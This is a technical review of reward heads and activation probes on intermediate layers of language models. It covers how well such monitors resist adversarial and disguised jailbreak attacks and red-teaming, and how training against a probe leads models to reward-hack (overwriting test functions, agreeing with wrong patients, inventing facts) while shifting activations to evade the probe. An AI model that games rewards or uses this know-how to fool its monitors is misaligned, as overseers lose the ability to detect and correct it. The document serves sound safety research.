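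*Alignment is Localized* (2025) seems to support attaching a reward head near the middle of the network. It used a regression to find which layers' changes best predicted the effect of preference tuning, and only layer 8 of 16 received a non-zero weight. But this type of regression tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others, and neighbouring layers are highly correlated. The study also measured where tuning changes a model, which may not be where a head reads preference best.

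### Sparse features as inputs to a reward head

Preference is easier to read from hidden states when the task is narrower. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built small reward heads for truthfulness and safety on frozen models. They used existing sparse autoencoders to find 128 features that were active more often in preferred responses and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. Each feature has a direction in activation space. The head projects the last token's activation onto these 256 directions and passes the results through a small network with 0.13 million trainable parameters.

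The researchers read layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B (about 50% depth), layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B (74%) and layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B (47%). These choices are weak evidence about which depth is best. For Gemma-2-9B, sparse autoencoders were available only for layers 9, 20 and 31, so the researchers compared those three and picked the deepest.

The accuracy columns in the next table show how often each head on layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B ranked the preferred response higher. The dense head reads the whole activation.

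| Input to the head | Accuracy, safety (%) | Accuracy, red-teaming (%) | Accuracy, truthfulness (%) | Safety score after training the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 | 79.9 |
| 256 random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 | Not reported |
| Whole activation (dense) | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 | 78.7 |

Random directions score only 1.4 to 2.9 points lower than directions chosen with an autoencoder, so this layer contains plenty of easily readable information about these tasks.

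For the last column, the model wrote pairs of responses, and the head discarded any pair in which the supposedly better response scored lower. The model then trained on the remaining pairs. Without any filter, its safety score was 78.1%. The sparse head gave the better result despite being slightly less accurate on the original test data. Liu and colleagues argue that the sparse head's features change less when the text comes from the model instead of the dataset. But its lead of 1.2 points is about one standard error on a test set of 1,000 examples, and its leads on the other two tasks were 0.9 and 0.3 points.

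### Intermediate layers and intermediate tokens

"Intermediate" can refer to a position in the network or in the text, and developers can choose the two independently. In a 32-layer model, a head on layer 16 that reads the last token has access to the whole response after half the processing, while a head on layer 32 that reads the middle token has access to half the response after all the processing.

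The standard loss trains only the score at the final token. The head can still compute a score at any earlier token, but Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that these scores are mostly noise. In a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the better response had the higher score 51.1% of the time when responses were scored halfway through, compared with 92.6% at the end.

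Nikulkov added two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. With `r_k` as the score at token k and K as the last token, they are:

`lookahead = Σ (r_k − r_K)²`

`smoothness = Σ (r_(k−1) − r_k)²`

Training treats the later score in each bracket as a fixed target, so the earlier score moves towards the later one, not the other way round. The aim is for each score to equal the average final reward given the text so far.

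In the Llama model, accuracy at the halfway token rose to 84.7%, and accuracy at the end hardly changed (92.5%). The highest halfway accuracy was 88.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had started at 60.1%. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, halfway accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%.

In one example, the reward model scores a list of Fibonacci numbers that contains a 10 where there should be an 8. The score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. Some reinforcement learning methods need a separate value model to make this kind of running prediction. Using one model as both the reward model and the value model reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with no loss in quality. The head was attached to the last layer throughout.

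Which tokens a head reads can matter more than which layer it reads. Li and Zhu tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons at length before it answers. Their head's AUROC within each problem was 0.672 when it read the reasoning and the answer together, and 0.884 when it read only the answer. They suggest that activations during the reasoning reflect ideas that the model later corrects. The accuracy of the chosen answers improved much less, from 86.3% to 87.0%.

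### Ranking responses and training on the score

Most of the hidden-state heads above only rank finished responses, where scoring errors tend to do less harm than in reinforcement learning. Suppose a reward head gives a very high score to a meaningless phrase that appears in one of every 10,000 responses. In best-of-64 sampling, the phrase appears among the candidates for about 0.6% of prompts, and selecting it doesn't make the model more likely to write it again. In reinforcement learning, each update makes the phrase more common, until it may appear in most responses.

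Training also produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from, so its errors tend to grow. Huo and colleagues tried to detect such responses using the reward model's last-layer activations. They grouped the activations of labelled examples by quality and skipped any training response that was far from every group. The trained model's win rate against the original rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, whereas skipping the same number of responses at random lowered it to 54.3%.

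A head that reads the generator's activations can also become outdated during reinforcement learning, even if its judgements were sound at the start. Training changes the generator's weights, which changes the activations the head was trained to read. This doesn't happen in best-of-N sampling, where the weights stay fixed. An ordinary reward model avoids the problem even during reinforcement learning because it has its own trunk, which doesn't change.

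Huang and colleagues accept the problem so that the reward head has up-to-date information about the model being trained. They combine that model's last-layer activations with those of the reward model, and retrain the head after every update. On a chat benchmark, this raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points over the same reinforcement learning method with an ordinary reward model.

The retraining uses no new human judgements. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. This can keep the head matched to the changing activations, but if the head already scores a bad response too highly, retraining will reinforce the mistake.

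## Whether intermediate heads are harder to fool

An attacker who can't change a model's weights can still choose its inputs and keep trying until a monitor misses one. When Anthropic announced its classifiers that use probes, it argued that attackers can trick Claude's final output but that "it's much harder to manipulate its internal representations". It did not report a test of this claim. If the claim is true, a developer has a reason to attach a monitor to an intermediate layer even when a last-layer head is just as accurate on ordinary data.

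The argument for an intermediate head has four steps:

1. The attacker tunes an input until the model's output changes.
2. Small changes can build up from layer to layer, so the input can change the output while leaving the activations halfway through much as they were.
3. A head on a middle layer reads those nearly unchanged activations, so its score hardly moves.
4. The score was right for the original input, so it is still right for the altered one.

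All of this depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who only wants to change the output has no reason to disturb the middle layers. But if a head there can block the attack, the attacker has a strong incentive to disturb those layers too, and can tune the input against the head and the output together. Nothing in the four steps implies that this is difficult.

A second argument applies to language models, which have to work out what the user wants before they can give a useful answer. A harmful request should therefore leave some trace in the activations however the user disguises it. Disguises do seem to make the answers less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions under two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other. But a linear head measures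 only one direction in activations made up of thousands of numbers, so it may miss the trace.

### Inside an attacked image classifier

Image classifiers are good for testing the first argument because researchers can precisely limit how much the attacker changes the input. In the standard test, the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people barely notice.

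Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, fine-tuned a 152-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained a linear probe at each depth and then attacked the network's final output on 128 images. The probes stayed almost as accurate as before at all but the last few layers, and the attacker's target class became likely only at the very end of the network.

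Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the probes at five depths, from the first layer to near the last. Each time, the accuracy of the targeted probe fell to zero, but probes at distant depths kept working. An attack on a middle layer left the early and late probes mostly intact, and an attack on an early layer left the middle and late ones intact. They call this adversarial layer decorrelation.

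A head in the middle of this network therefore gets no protection from its position when an attack targets it. Some layers may still resist better than others, but a test in which every targeted probe scores zero can't show that, though weaker attacks might. The decorrelation suggests that heads at several depths are hard to fool at once with a single image.

### The CrossMax rule

Averaging the scores from all the layers is a poor way to use this, because a single layer with an enormous score can outvote the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's rule, CrossMax, limits how much any one layer can do. Each layer's head first gives every class a score, and the rule then:

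- subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores
- subtracts from each class the highest value that the class now has at any layer
- gives each class its third-highest remaining value, and picks the class with the highest result.

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a dog so that the last of five layers strongly favours "car". The numbers are invented, and each cell lists the values for dog, car and ship in that order.

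| Layer | Original scores | After subtracting the layer's highest | After subtracting the class's highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, −1 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, −1 |
| 3 | 5, 1, 2 | 0, −4, −3 | 0, −4, 0 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 0 | 0, −1, −4 | 0, −1, −1 |
| 5 (last) | 2, 20, 1 | −18, 0, −19 | −18, 0, −16 |
| Result | Mean: 4.0, 5.4, 0.8 | | Third highest: 0, −3, −1 |

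The mean gives car, while CrossMax gives dog. No class can score above 0, and dog stays at 0 as long as three layers rank it first. To succeed, the attacker has to change the top-ranked class in at least three of the five layers.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their best system using CrossMax correctly classified about 72% of attacked images from CIFAR-10 and about 48% from CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. An undefended network gets almost none right. The best earlier defences on a public leaderboard, which unlike this system had trained on attacked images, scored 74% and 43%.

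The system's networks also receive several blurred and noisy copies of each image at different resolutions, and the best version combines three networks. The multi-resolution input alone gave 41% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on CIFAR-100. Applying CrossMax across the layers raised these figures to 53% and 46%.

But applying CrossMax to three checkpoints from the end of one training run, without using the intermediate layers, gave 68% and 48%. Decorrelation between layers can't explain that gain. Neighbouring checkpoints may also be hard to fool together, or CrossMax may have made the test attacks fail for some other reason.

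### Claimed and retested accuracy

The usual attacks calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the score, then change all the pixels in the most damaging direction. In the table above, dog's result stays at exactly 0 when any layer's scores change slightly, and car's result depends on one layer at a time. Such a rule gives these attacks little information about how to change the pixels, so they can fail even when a fooling image exists. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a defence look stronger than it is.

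In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr published *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, later retitled *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They showed that CrossMax masks gradients and reported that attacks tailored to the defence reduced its accuracy to near zero.

That first result was wrong. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) pointed out that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds and applied the limit of 8 to changes from the previous round's image instead of the original. The changes could add up to 160 out of 255, which is plainly visible. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake. With the limit enforced, the retest still reduced accuracy to 11% and 14%.

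| Version and test | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best version, original test | 72 | 48 |
| Released version, before the stronger attacks | 62 | 48 |
| Released version, corrected stronger attacks | 11 | 14 |
| Version with heads at 54 depths, Fort's preliminary test | Not reported | Above 20 |

Fort says that the retest used a simple demonstration version of the defence, and that a stronger version kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Fort also says that some successful attacks may not be errors. When Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, most people agreed with the network, choosing "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea.

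This is a reasonable complaint about how researchers count errors. Still, two images and a short list of answers can't account for a drop of 34 points on one dataset and 51 on the other. Even Fort's own figure is less than half of the original claim, and part of that may come from the multi-resolution input.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan found independence between layers using attacks that each targeted one layer. Most of the benefit disappeared when the attacker targeted the layers in combination.

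### Probing for weaknesses with feedback

People who attack a chatbot change words rather than pixels, and they usually have no access to the model's internals. They write a prompt, see how the system responds and try again. Their success against a probe can depend heavily on what they learn from each attempt.

Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, retrained the high-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues on layer 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, at 38% depth. Its average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets was 0.91. They asked GPT-5 to write high-stakes conversations that the probe would score as low-stakes, five at a time for 20 rounds, and told it after each round which ones had worked. The probe missed 8% of these conversations in the first round and 64% in the second half of the runs. When GPT-5 tried to cause false alarms instead, its success rate rose from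 20% to 88%.

Not every attacker learned this well. With OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-120B as the attacker, the miss rate stayed at about 4% throughout. Results also varied a lot between runs. Google's Gemma 3 27B got 78% of its conversations past the probe in one run and none in two others.

The 64% probably overstates the danger from a real attacker. GPT-5 could choose any subject, including those where the probe was already weak, whereas someone who wants help with a particular attack has to ask about that attack. A second OpenAI model also labelled which conversations were high-stakes, and Blandfort and Graham disagreed with some of its labels, such as when it counted trouble updating the address on an investment account as high-stakes. The rise from 8% to 64% is still hard to dismiss, because the same model did the labelling for both figures.

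Attackers with full access to a model can shape its activations to pass internal monitors, as Bailey and colleagues showed in December 2024 (cited by Blandfort and Graham). Reading several layers should make this harder, because the attacker has to satisfy more readings at once, but the CrossMax episode is a reason not to rely on it without a strong test.

### Disguised requests to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes against an attacker with a fixed goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each harmful request in their test set into a story. This could have removed the harm, so a separate model compared the answers to the stories with the answers that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original requests.

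The selected probe missed 42% of these adaptive prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, missed 21%. With 431 prompts, each figure has a standard error of 2 to 2.5 points, so the difference is too large to be sampling noise.

All the probes in the next table read the layer halfway through the model. Some were trained with one pooling rule and are used with another.

| Classifier | Adaptive prompts missed (%) | Known jailbreaks missed (%) | Undisguised short attacks missed (%) | False alarms, long ordinary prompts (%) |
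|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention within windows (selected) | 42.5 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Same training, maximum pooling in use | 23.0 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Attention | 43.4 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 35.5 | 3.3 | 9.4 | 1.2 |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 3.9 | 0.8 | 8.4 | 44.0 |
| Linear, mean | 47.6 | 70.5 | 13.7 | 0.5 |
| Linear, EMA | 14.2 | 3.0 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
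| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 20.7 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 33.9 | 10.6 | 16.0 | 0.2 |

The selected probe and Flash both missed 8.6% of undisguised attacks, but the probe missed far more than Flash when stories disguised the attacks. This weakens the case that internal representations are harder to fool, because the probe reads Flash's own activations. Asking Flash to assess the prompt worked better than reading its middle layer before it answered.

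By contrast, the selected probe missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. These jailbreaks are published tricks, such as adding a fixed string to a request, that people developed to make models comply, without any of these probes in mind. The result roughly matches what the four-step argument predicts for an attacker who ignores the head. But the probe may also be reacting partly to the tricks' strange wording, since it caught more of the jailbreaks than of the undisguised attacks.

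### What else changes the miss rate

Every probe in the table uses the same layer, so the layer can't explain their differences. The designs that Kramár and colleagues tried at that layer missed between 4% and 51% of the adaptive prompts. Part of this range arises because some probes flag prompts more readily than others. The probe that missed only 4% also flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts, which would make it useless in a product.

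The pooling method affects a probe's miss rate even when false-alarm rates are similar. Replacing the selected probe's windows with maximum pooling at inference cut its misses from 42% to 23%, about level with Flash, while false alarms on long ordinary prompts rose only from 1.2% to 1.9%. Kramár and colleagues chose the seed and threshold separately for each version, and the maximum-pooling version varied much more between seeds, so a repeat might find a smaller gap. On the known jailbreaks, the linear probe missed 70% with averaging and 3% with an EMA. Both versions should have done well if reading a middle layer were enough to resist attacks aimed at the output.

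Training data had a smaller effect here. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training set reduced its misses on the adaptive prompts from 43% to 36%. None of the probes was trained on jailbreaks or adaptive prompts, and training on either might have helped more.

Feedback helped this attacker much less than it helped GPT-5. In an earlier version of the test, the attacking model had ten turns and was told after each one whether it had passed the monitor and whether it had obtained a harmful answer. Ten independent first attempts did better than these ten turns, most likely because the goal was fixed, so the attacker could change the wording but not the subject. Searching over the instructions given to the attacking model, however, raised its success rate on a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

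Flash, as a second stage, can't catch the disguised prompts that the probe scores as clearly harmless, because the cascade doesn't send it those prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Red-teaming Anthropic's system

Anthropic ran the largest test, with human testers. Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties of up to $35,000 for a single method that would get Claude to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got Claude to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the all-layer probe and found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No method got Claude to answer all eight questions.

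| System | Attempts (thousands) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Cascade with the all-layer probe | 198 | 1 | 0.005 |

The last system has the lowest rate, but a single vulnerability is very little evidence. If the system were as weak as the cascade without a probe, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none nearly half the time. The result therefore shows that the new system is hard to break, but not that the probe made it harder to break.

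A bounty programme that finds no method for getting all eight questions answered also doesn't settle whether intermediate heads are harder to fool. Testers in the programme found no such method against the cascade of text classifiers either, but experts working outside it later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

The test results count in the probe's favour, because fooling the probe alone is enough to get past the cascade, and testers rarely got past it by any means in over 1,700 hours. But this probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, so an attack has to look less suspicious than the most suspicious 5.5% or so of ordinary exchanges. The selected Gemini probe makes the final decision itself and flagged only 0.7% of ordinary short requests. Much of the apparent difference in robustness between the two companies' probes could come from the different thresholds. The attackers,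 the subject matter and the number of layers also differ.

In Anthropic's comparison on a fixed collection of past attacks, the probe did better than the smaller text classifier and slightly worse than the one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. This doesn't show that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text. The gain from combining the probe with the Haiku classifier supports the claim that an attacker does worse against the two together, which is narrower than the claim in the announcement. That gain was also measured on attacks that nobody had adapted to the combination.

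### Comparing layers under attack

None of these language-model tests isolates the effect of depth. Google's probes all read one layer, and Anthropic compared all layers with smaller sets of layers on the same fixed collection of past attacks.

The image experiment comes closer to a direct comparison of depths, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the same kind of probe at five depths of one network with the same limit on pixel changes. Accuracy fell to zero at all five, so the experiment doesn't show which depth is hardest to fool. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that probes on middle layers were harder to evade than those on early or late layers, but in that experiment, training was changing the model's own weights.

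A fair comparison would train the same head on the same data at each layer and set every threshold to the same false positive rate. Each head would then face a new attacker, with the same number of attempts and the same feedback. The attacks would have to be weak enough to fail against some heads. Without a test like this on the model in question, a developer has no good reason to expect a middle-layer head to be harder to fool than one on the last layer.

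## What training against a probe does to the layer it reads

Suppose a layer's activation is only two numbers. A probe reads the first, and the later layers use the sum of both. Before training, a harmful case produces (1, 0) and a harmless one (0, 0), so the probe scores them 1 and 0. Training to lower the probe's score then changes the harmful case's activation to (0.2, 0.8). The sum is still 1, so the later layers do the same thing as before, but the probe's score is now 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe no longer flags the case.

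The model still holds the information, so a new probe trained on the new activations could again tell the two cases apart using the sum or the second number alone. The danger is that nobody trains one, because the old probe's low scores make the training look successful.

This kind of change requires new weights, so an attacker who controls only the inputs can't cause it. Real activations also leave far more room for it, because a linear probe on a layer of width 4,096 reads one direction, and training can move content into any of the other 4,095.

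### Drift and semantic evasion

Let p be a fixed probe and x a text. The original model has the activations `h_before(x)` on that text, and the trained model has `h_after(x)`. Representation drift is the difference in score:

`drift(x) = p(h_after(x)) − p(h_before(x))`

In the two-number example, drift is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both terms use the same text, so only a change inside the model can produce drift.

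A model can also get past a probe without drift, by writing harmful text that the probe would have misjudged from the start, which is called semantic evasion. To detect it, a researcher runs the new text through the original model and checks whether `p(h_before(x))` is already low.

Semantic evasion and drift both lower a probe's score, and their effects add up. Suppose a probe scores the reward hacks a model writes early in training at 0.9. Later hacks look different, and the probe scores them at 0.6 on the original model's activations and 0.2 on the trained model's. Semantic evasion accounts for 0.3 of the drop, and drift for the other 0.4.

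Drift is more worrying than semantic evasion, where a developer could at least have found the probe's mistake before training. Drift doesn't show in the text, and it may also disrupt other tools that read the same layer.

But drift doesn't show that the probe caused the change, since any training alters activations. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Google's small Gemma-3-1B to prefer less toxic replies, using pairs of replies ranked by a text classifier. This run used no probe, yet existing toxicity probes ended with an AUROC of 0.866. When a probe ranked the pairs instead, other probes not used in the ranking ended at 0.938. Each figure comes from a single noisy run, so repeating the runs could easily reverse the order, but a probe can clearly lose accuracy without anyone training against it.

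### Through the probe or only through the reward

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, distinguishes several ways to use a model's internals in training. Two of them put a probe's score into the objective. The more direct one adds the score to the loss:

`loss = task loss + λ × p(h)`

Training then differentiates through the probe. For a linear probe, the gradient at the activation points along the probe's direction w, which gives every update a direction for moving the activation to lower the score. The second term doesn't require the text to change.

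The other way is to subtract a penalty from the reward in reinforcement learning when the probe flags a response. The update then uses only the resulting number. Let π(x) be the probability that the model writes response x, and R(x) the reward after the penalty. Because R depends on activations, it depends on the weights too, so the full gradient of the average reward has two parts:

`Σ π(x) × ∇log π(x) × R(x)  +  Σ π(x) × ∇R(x)`

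The first sum changes which responses the model writes, and the second changes how the model represents a given response. Standard reinforcement learning leaves out the second sum, so one might expect a penalty to produce semantic evasion but no drift. In February 2026, Nanda listed how much harder a probe is to break without gradients as an open question.

With gradients, a fixed probe can fail within a few steps. A team from ETH Zurich and Tübingen ran the experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They started from models that comply with harmful requests, including a Llama 3 8B from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse. A linear probe read layer 19 of 32, and its loss for each token was:

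`max(0, 1 + z)`

Here z is the probe's score before any sigmoid, and positive values count as harmful. The loss is zero once z is below −1. A KL term kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions.

The probe loss went to zero, but the answers stayed harmful. An automated judge's harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, never fell below 0.40 for any model or type of fixed probe. In the first five steps on the Llama model, the activations of harmful and harmless answers moved together along the probe's direction until the harmful ones crossed the threshold.

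This is even simpler than the two-number example. If training subtracts the same vector d from every activation, a linear probe's score becomes:

`w · (h − d) + b = (w · h + b) − w · d`

Every score falls by the same amount, so the ranking and AUROC don't change, but the probe's recall at the old threshold can drop to zero. A new probe trained on the shifted activations worked about as well as one trained on the original model's activations.

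AUROC is a poor test for drift because it can't reveal a shift that affects all scores equally. Wehner and Fritz sent a loss through a probe while fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B on toxic comments with λ = 1. The probes they trained against finished with AUROCs of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after the same fine-tuning without a probe term. The share of toxic replies also barely changed, at 35% with the probe term and 38% without it, a gap well within the noise on 100 test prompts.

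### A penalty from a probe at layer 22

Gupta and Jenner had already shown in *RL-Obfuscation* that language models can learn to evade activation monitors when training rewards them for it. In November 2026, Wong and colleagues tested the more ordinary case, in which the reward is for doing a task and the probe is there to discourage cheating. They trained the 36-layer Qwen3-4B on the three tasks for which they had built probes. Each reward had a loophole:

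- In coding, the model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. It could collect both without solving the problem by replacing the function that ran the tests.
- In medical chat, it earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, but also 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion.
- In biographies, the reward counted detail twice, which made it profitable to invent facts.

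Each training step used 16 prompts with 16 responses each, and compared each response's reward with the average for its prompt. Runs lasted 400 steps, or 200 for biographies. The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data.

The findings may not carry over to frontier models. Qwen3-4B is small, and the researchers trained adapters (small sets of added weights) rather than its original weights. They also knew every loophole in advance and could label every hack, which a developer facing a new problem can't do. The drift measurements below come from the coding environment.

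In the basic coding experiment, the team's deception probe (the one trained without coding data) read layer 22 of the model being trained. Each response it flagged lost 3 points, the same number awarded for passing the tests.

Most runs ended in reward hacking anyway. The trained models also solved slightly fewer problems than the original model when the researchers closed the loophole, whereas models trained without one improved.

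Across the penalty runs, semantic evasion came first, with the model beginning to produce hacks that the probe would also have missed on the original model's activations. Drift followed once hacking had become the dominant behaviour, and averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). Testing only the final model would reveal both effects but not their order.

A penalty on the reward was enough to produce drift, even though the update leaves out the term that would produce it directly. Wong and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), from whom they took the measure. They don't establish how the drift happens. Perhaps the updates that make low-scoring responses more likely also strengthen the internal states behind them, which then appear on other texts too. Or a model that has practised a hack thousands of times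 may come to represent it as a normal way to finish the task, which would leave a deception probe with less to detect. The second explanation can't fully account for the drift, because it also appeared in a run with no hacking.

### Why the drift was local

Wong and colleagues had also trained probes at four other layers. The reward did not depend on these probes, so the team could use them to measure drift elsewhere in the model.

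| Layer | Relative depth | Average drift after training |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25% | None |
| 18 | 50% | Negative, smaller than at layer 22 |
| 22 (used for the penalty) | 61% | Negative, large |
| 27 | 75% | Slightly positive |
| 35 | 97% | Slightly positive |

Layer 27 computes its activations from layer 22's, but layer 22 can change a lot without layer 27 changing as much, because a layer after 22 can undo the change. In the two-number example, a later layer could subtract 0.8 from the second number and add 0.8 to the first. The activation would then be (1, 0) again, and a probe on that layer would score it as before.

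If the pattern holds in other models, a developer could use a probe a few layers away to check the probe used in training. But all five probes were trained on the same examples to detect the same property, so they can't show whether the model's representation of anything else changed. The effects also weren't confined to layer 22 throughout training. In one run, the score at layer 35 rose early on, then fell back as drift began at layer 22.

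It's also uncertain whether the drift was concentrated at layer 22 because the penalty came from there. The researchers chose that layer because its probe worked best, so if training changed how the model represents hacking for some other reason, the change might still show up most clearly there. Repeating the experiment with the penalty at layer 27 would help separate the two explanations.

A second probe at a layer without drift can still fail, because every layer processes the same text and semantic evasion changes the text. The experiments with language models as judges give some idea of how much evading one monitor can weaken others. In three runs with a penalty from one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 points on the same responses.

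### A probe that decayed while the outputs looked fine

One coding run never produced a reward hack. Its probe had a low threshold and at the start flagged about 60% of responses, all false alarms. By step 400 it flagged almost none, and average drift had reached −0.2, about half the typical drift in runs that produced hacks.

The probe became more accurate on the training responses, because every flag that disappeared had been a false positive. But when Wong and colleagues tested it on a fixed set of known hacks, written by models from earlier runs, its recall had dropped from 89% to 48%. The texts were identical before and after training, so semantic evasion can't explain the drop.

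A developer watching this run would have seen no hacks and fewer and fewer false alarms. If the model had discovered the loophole later, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks in a set like this one. A lower threshold might recover some of the lost recall, since these figures apply to a fixed threshold. It would restore the recall if all scores had moved down together, as they did in the ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiment.

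This is only one run, but the check that exposed the problem is easy to repeat. A developer can set aside labelled texts, run them through the model at regular checkpoints, and record AUROC and recall at the working threshold. If recall falls but AUROC holds steady, that suggests the scores have shifted, while a fall in both means the probe's direction separates the two classes less well than before.

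### Monitors with random errors

A monitor can fail in training because it was inaccurate to begin with, or because the model learns to exploit its particular mistakes. To separate these causes, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. Random mistakes have no pattern, so the model can't learn to cause them.

The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat the real ones at preventing hacks and preserving performance, even though the real probe had been 76% accurate in earlier tests and the language-model judge had been 86% accurate.

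Around the time hacking starts to rise sharply, the model solves roughly 35% of the problems it honestly attempts. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55, and each flag subtracts 3. The last two columns combine these values with each monitor's error rates before training.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged (%) | Honest attempts flagged (%) | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
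|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70 | 30 | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51 | 10 | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Probe, low threshold | 88 | 40 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Language-model judge | 67 | 3.5 | 1.48 | 1.45 |

Only the first monitor gave honest attempts a higher reward than hacks. With the standard probe, hacks received 0.7 points more from the beginning, so the reward favored hacking before the model learned any evasion.

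The judge should have done much better than the 70% random monitor, because the judge left hacks with almost no advantage. It didn't, which makes sense only if its error rates rose during training. A random monitor's error rates stay the same however much the model adapts. A developer choosing a monitor for training therefore can't rely only on its accuracy before training, and should also test how predictable its mistakes are.

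These averages don't account for how often the model comes across an unflagged hack. A probe that flags 88% of hacks leaves few unflagged hacks for training to reinforce, which may be why the low-threshold run never started hacking even though a hack would have earned more reward.

### Stronger penalties

Wong and colleagues varied three things: the size of the penalty, the threshold, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or proportional to the score. They summarised the pressure in each setup with a ratio, averaged over the first 20 steps:

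`monitor dominance = size of the penalty / (compile reward + test reward)`

For example, if a probe flags 10% of responses and each flag subtracts 3 points, the average penalty is 0.3 points per response. A model that solves 20% of the problems earns about 1.1 points per response, so the ratio of penalty to reward is about 0.27.

A higher ratio was associated with less hacking (correlation −0.65) and more negative drift (−0.24). Based on the squared correlations, the ratio explains about 42% of the variation in hacking but only 6% of the variation in drift. Strong penalties therefore carry a risk of drift, but their strength poorly predicts how much drift a given run will have.

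Weak penalties were no safer. When the penalty was small or the probe caught few hacks, the model learned to hack despite occasionally being penalized, without needing to evade the probe.

At the other extreme, some runs collapsed into worthless responses. This happened in 40% of runs with a proportional penalty of up to 6 points, twice the reward for passing the tests. An honest answer with a probe score of 0.5 loses 3 points, which leaves it with 0.5 if it's correct and −2.5 if it's wrong. A trivial piece of code with a probe score of 0.03 loses only 0.18 and keeps 0.32, so solving a hard problem earns just 0.18 points more than not trying.

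Runs that collapsed while training against a probe had an average drift of −0.62, the largest in the study. Wong and colleagues count these runs as monitor evasion, although the model had stopped doing everything, including cheating. Only 12 of the 670 training runs collapsed, and two of those used a different way of scoring the tests.

### Probes trained on the model's own hacks

The standard probe had not been trained on examples of the hack it was meant to catch. Wong and colleagues also trained an in-domain probe on responses from three unmonitored runs in which the model had learned the coding hack. They used this second probe as a penalty in new runs with the same three seeds and with seven others.

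It suppressed hacking in both groups, and no run with any of the original three seeds broke out. Drift was 0.00 on the original seeds (95% interval −0.01 to 0.01) but −0.32 on the new ones (−0.36 to −0.27), which is at least as large as with the standard probe.

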